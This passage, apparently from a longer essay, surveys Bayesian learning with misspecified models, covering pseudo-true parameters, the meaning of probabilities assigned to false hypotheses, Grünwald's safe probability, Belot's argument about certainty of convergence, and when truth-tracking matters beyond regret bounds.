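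A learner can be wrong about causal structure in the same way. Suppose half of a doctor's patients exercise, half sleep well, and 80% either do both or do neither. Exercise might cause good sleep, or good sleep might cause exercise. Either structure can produce these figures, so both forecast equally well. But if the doctor persuades everyone to exercise, the first structure predicts that 80% will sleep well, and the second predicts 50%. A learner whose class contains only the wrong structure can predict the original figures perfectly and still recommend a useless treatment. Assigning exercise at random would expose the error, but observing patients without intervening would not.

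Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson (2024), in *True and Pseudo-True Parameters*, study when a decision should rest on the best-fitting value in a wrong model. In one example, an official wants to set a subsidy equal to the average effect of a treatment. Suppose the treatment is a training course, and a lottery decides who is offered a place. The course would raise the earnings of half the population by $2,000, and these people attend only if they win. It would do nothing for the other half, who never attend, so the average effect is $1,000. Winners earn $1,000 more than losers on average, and their attendance rate is 50 percentage points higher. The standard method divides the first difference by the second and gets $2,000, which is the average effect only if the course helps everyone equally. The model that assumes equal effects is wrong here, yet it fits the data perfectly. If the loss grows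 with the square of the error, a $2,000 subsidy is as bad as no subsidy, because each is off by $1,000.

Within a class of priors suited to this kind of fitting, Andrews and colleagues characterize when a Bayesian's beliefs concentrate on the best-fitting value. For this to happen, the Bayesian must start by treating the model's error as negligible and go on believing that the error is as small as possible, even after the data show that the model is badly wrong. With seemingly small changes to the prior, beliefs no longer concentrate on the best-fitting value.

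Andrews and colleagues also offer a way to report the remaining uncertainty. Suppose that, under a model, two measurements should both equal the quantity of interest, but one is 9 and the other is 11. The best-fitting value is 10. One existing approach limits the combined size of the errors, measured as the square root of the sum of their squares. If the limit is 2, the true value must lie within 1 of 10. If both measurements had been 10, the true value could have been as far away as 1.41, so the range gets narrower as the model fits worse. The intervals of Andrews and colleagues get wider instead. They assume, roughly, that the errors are equally likely to point in any direction, which in this example gives a 95% interval of about 10 ± 12.7. The interval is evidently this wide because two measurements give very little information about an error they may share. The method also needs more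 measurements than unknowns. The lottery model has one of each, so it always fits, and its fit can't reveal that it is wrong.

Some arguments for truth-tracking overstate how much an agent must get right. The robot at the river needed to be right about the bridges but not about the lamp. However, another reader of *Embedded World-Models* infers that an agent acts suboptimally unless its model has the same structure as the world, citing Conant and Ashby's theorem that every good regulator of a system must be a model of it.

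Having the true hypothesis in the class is not always enough either. *Bayesian Orgulity* (Belot, 2013) gives an example in which a learner has to work out whether a coin has a two-thirds bias towards heads or towards tails, and whether it is a nickel, a dime or a quarter. The learner can work out the bias from the tosses but not the type of coin, even if its class contains the right combination.

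### What the probability of a false hypothesis means

Both standards leave it unclear what a learner's posterior means. If P(h) meant the probability that h is true, a learner that knows that every hypothesis in its class is false would have to give each one probability zero. Vassend calls this the interpretive problem in *New Semantics for Bayesian Inference* (2018). In one of his examples, researchers study language families using trees in which languages split instantly and stay separate forever. The researchers know that languages do not behave like this, but they still give the trees positive probabilities.

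Walker (2013), in *Bayesian inference with misspecified models*, acknowledges that misspecification changes what the prior means. Vassend describes Walker's proposal as making the prior about which hypothesis is closest to the truth. De Blasi, in *Discussion on article "Bayesian inference with misspecified models" by Stephen G. Walker*, adds that Walker treats predictive distributions as guesses that obey a form of symmetry, which requires fewer assumptions about how the data arise.

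Vassend objects that "h is closest to the truth" is a different statement from h and makes no definite forecasts. In the two-coin class, the 0.75 hypothesis is closer to the truth in KL divergence whenever the coin's bias is above one half. If all biases above one half are equally likely, the first toss lands heads with probability 0.75. After one head, the probability of another is 0.78, but under the 0.75 hypothesis it is still 0.75 because the tosses are independent. Bayes' rule needs the probability of the evidence given the statement being evaluated, and here the two statements give different probabilities.

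Vassend's own solution reinterprets the learner's attitude towards the hypothesis, not the hypothesis itself. P(h) becomes the learner's confidence in h as the member of the class closest to the truth, and Vassend revises the axioms of probability to match. This requires a measure of closeness, which depends on the learner's purpose. Suppose a learner uses straight lines to predict wind speed from air pressure, and the true relation is a gentle curve. An engineer who wants a building to survive storms cares about a line's largest error, and very steep lines cannot be closest by that measure. If closeness depends instead on a line's smallest error, every line that crosses the curve is perfect, and steep lines are more likely to cross it. So the same background knowledge supports different priors for different purposes. Most Bayesians deny this, because they think purposes belong in the utilities.

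This reading works better for comparing hypotheses than for judging a whole class. In the earlier paper *Bayesian Statistical Inference and Approximate Truth*, Vassend (2016) argued that Bayesianism can accommodate the idea that one hypothesis is closer to the truth than another, but can't easily accommodate the idea that a hypothesis is approximately true in an absolute sense.

Sprenger (2017) instead reads P(h) as the probability that h would be true if some hypothesis in the class were true. Vassend takes this to mean the probability that h is true in the possible world most similar to ours in which the class contains the truth. He argues that the two readings are then equivalent, because any ranking of hypotheses by closeness to the truth gives a ranking of worlds by similarity to ours, and vice versa. A reply, *Vassend on Verisimilitude and Counterfactual Probabilities* (2022), finds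 that the idea is basically correct but the technical details need correcting.

A calculation suggests that Bayes' rule fits only a simpler version of Sprenger's reading. Suppose all biases are equally likely beforehand and 5,020 of 10,000 tosses land heads. The bias then has about a 66% probability of exceeding one half, which would make 0.75 closer to the truth than 0.25. A learner who considers only those two biases gives odds of more than 10¹⁹ to one for 0.75. These odds make sense if the learner is supposing that the coin has one of the two biases, but they then describe an imaginary coin. Vassend accepts that his readings may sometimes justify an update other than Bayes' rule.

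McLatchie and colleagues give posterior weights a more concrete meaning. In their predictively oriented posterior, a hypothesis's weight reflects the fraction of the data that it describes best. If a coin is fair and the two hypotheses put the probability of heads at 0.25 and 0.75, each gets half the weight, because one describes the tails better and the other the heads. This description is only approximate, because if the coin lands heads 60% of the time, the 0.75 hypothesis describes 60% of the flips best, but the right forecast requires giving it a weight of 0.7.

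### Stating what a wrong model is safe for

A learner could instead say which uses of a distribution are reliable, without claiming that the distribution is true. Grünwald (2016), in *Safe Probability*, develops this idea. The learner has a set 𝒫\* of distributions that might be true, but it predicts U from V with a single distribution P̃. One of his definitions makes P̃ safe if, for every P in 𝒫\*, every value v and every function g,

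E_P[ g(U) ] = E_P̃[ g(U) | V = v ].

If 𝒫\* contains the truth, the learner's predictions then do exactly as well on average as it expects, even when P̃ is false.

Suppose a doctor knows that 90% of patients recover but not how a certain symptom affects recovery. If she conditions every distribution in 𝒫\* on whether the patient has the symptom, the chance of recovery could be anything from 0 to 1, whether or not the patient has it. Statisticians call this loss of information dilation. Grünwald instead proposes ignoring the symptom and forecasting 0.9 for everyone.

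This forecast is safe to use for some bets but not for others. Suppose that 10% of patients have the symptom and never recover, while all the others do. A seller offers the doctor tickets that cost 85 cents each and pay $1 if the patient recovers. If he offers a ticket on every patient, she gains an average of 5 cents a ticket, as she expects. If he offers tickets only on patients with the symptom, she loses 85 cents on each one.

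Safety comes in degrees. In the strongest form, P̃ gives the correct probabilities for U whatever the value of V. Calibration is weaker, and requiring only that the forecasts have the right average is weaker still. A common mistake in the Monty Hall problem fails even this last requirement. A contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car, and the host then opens another door that hides a goat. Many people now give the contestant's door a probability of one half. They would do so whichever door the host opened, so their forecasts average one half, but the contestant's first choice is right only a third of the time.

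The two-coin class gives a simple example of a distribution that is safe for only one use. On a fair coin, an even mixture of the hypotheses gives the right probability for a single toss, but it gives two heads in a row a probability of 0.3125 instead of 0.25. The Bayesian learner fails a more basic requirement, that its expected loss match its actual loss. Once it is nearly certain of one coin, its expected loss is 0.562 nats per toss, but its average loss is 0.837. The learner can detect this gap from its own record without knowing the true bias.

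Grünwald would like every statistical analysis to come with a statement of what it is safe for. Topic models, for example, treat words as independent draws. They still identify the subjects of documents well, but nobody should use them to predict the next word of a sentence. He admits that his formulation is too complicated for this practice to be widely adopted, and he leaves causal claims to future work. Safety also depends on 𝒫\*, so the learner still needs a true, though partial, description of the world.

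### Certainty of reaching the truth

Some theorems show that Bayesian learners converge to the truth, and a defender of truth-tracking might cite them. Belot argues that these theorems count against Bayesianism as an account of rationality, because they require a learner to be certain of its own success.

One of Belot's examples is deciding whether an endless binary sequence encodes a rational number, that is, whether its digits eventually repeat in a fixed pattern. Under standard assumptions, a Bayesian learner assigns probability one to reaching the right answer. But someone who chooses the digits can prevent this by repeating a pattern until the learner is nearly certain that the number is rational, then supplying irregular digits until it is nearly certain of the opposite, and so on forever. Belot proves that for learners who are open-minded in a certain sense, failure is typical, meaning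 that the sequences on which they succeed form a negligible set by a standard topological criterion.

A Bayesian can question Belot's use of topology to define what is typical. As Belot explains, the topological idea of size can conflict with others. For example, one can divide the numbers between 0 and 1 into two sets, one topologically negligible and the other with a total length of zero. So even if failure is typical in Belot's sense, it may not be likely.

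Elga in 2016, and later Nielsen and Stewart in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, proposed credences that allow modesty by letting a learner doubt its own convergence. The usual theorems assume countable additivity, under which the probability that one of an infinite list of mutually exclusive events occurs is the sum of their probabilities. A Bayesian who rejects this rule can avoid being certain that it will converge. Gong and colleagues object in *Deceptive credences* (2021) that the proposed credences are not modest, because they can converge to certainty in a false hypothesis. Weatherson argued in 2015 that modesty requires imprecise probabilities instead.

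Rejecting countable additivity would not help the two-coin learner, whose class has only two members. That learner is certain it will succeed, but it fails when the coin is fair. Belot's argument therefore applies most strongly to learners who take a convergence theorem as evidence that they will find the truth. It does not show that truth is the wrong goal. A regret bound avoids the problem because it does not guarantee that the learner will find the truth.

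### What the disagreement turns on

Much of the dispute depends on whether the learner's goals concern observations or hidden facts. The scale's 2 kg error is harmless to someone who only wants to predict its readings, but it matters to someone working out a dose of medicine by body weight. The test for a given goal is whether two worlds could produce the same observations under every action open to the learner and yet differ in something that matters to that goal. If no two worlds could, a regret bound with the right loss and a rich enough set of policies may be enough. If two could, no evidence the learner can gather will tell them apart, and someone who demands the truth has to rely on assumptions too. Truth-tracking has a practical advantage mainly between these extremes, when a new measurement would reveal the hidden fact, such as putting a known 10 kg weight on the scale and seeing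 it read 12.

The sides also differ on whether the learner can foresee how it will use its beliefs. A best-in-class learner has to choose a loss first. The insurer's forecasts of claims were nearly perfect by the score it chose, but not for setting a price. An agent can test how much this matters by fitting a model to some of its decision problems and trying it on the rest, much as statisticians hold back data. If models fitted this way do almost as well on the held-back problems as a more general model, the agent has little reason to prefer the general one. The test is less informative about uses unlike any the agent has had so far.

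The answer may depend most on whether the agent can add hypotheses to its class. If it can't, requiring it to track the truth is pointless, and all that remains is to choose the right loss. An agent that can add hypotheses should treat matching the best current one as a temporary goal, because stopping there wastes the information in its errors. It can test whether to expand the class by comparing its loss with the loss it expected, adding a candidate hypothesis, and checking whether the improvement is worth the extra memory. If many additions have failed to reduce its loss, the agent has much less reason to keep looking, although the next one might still work.
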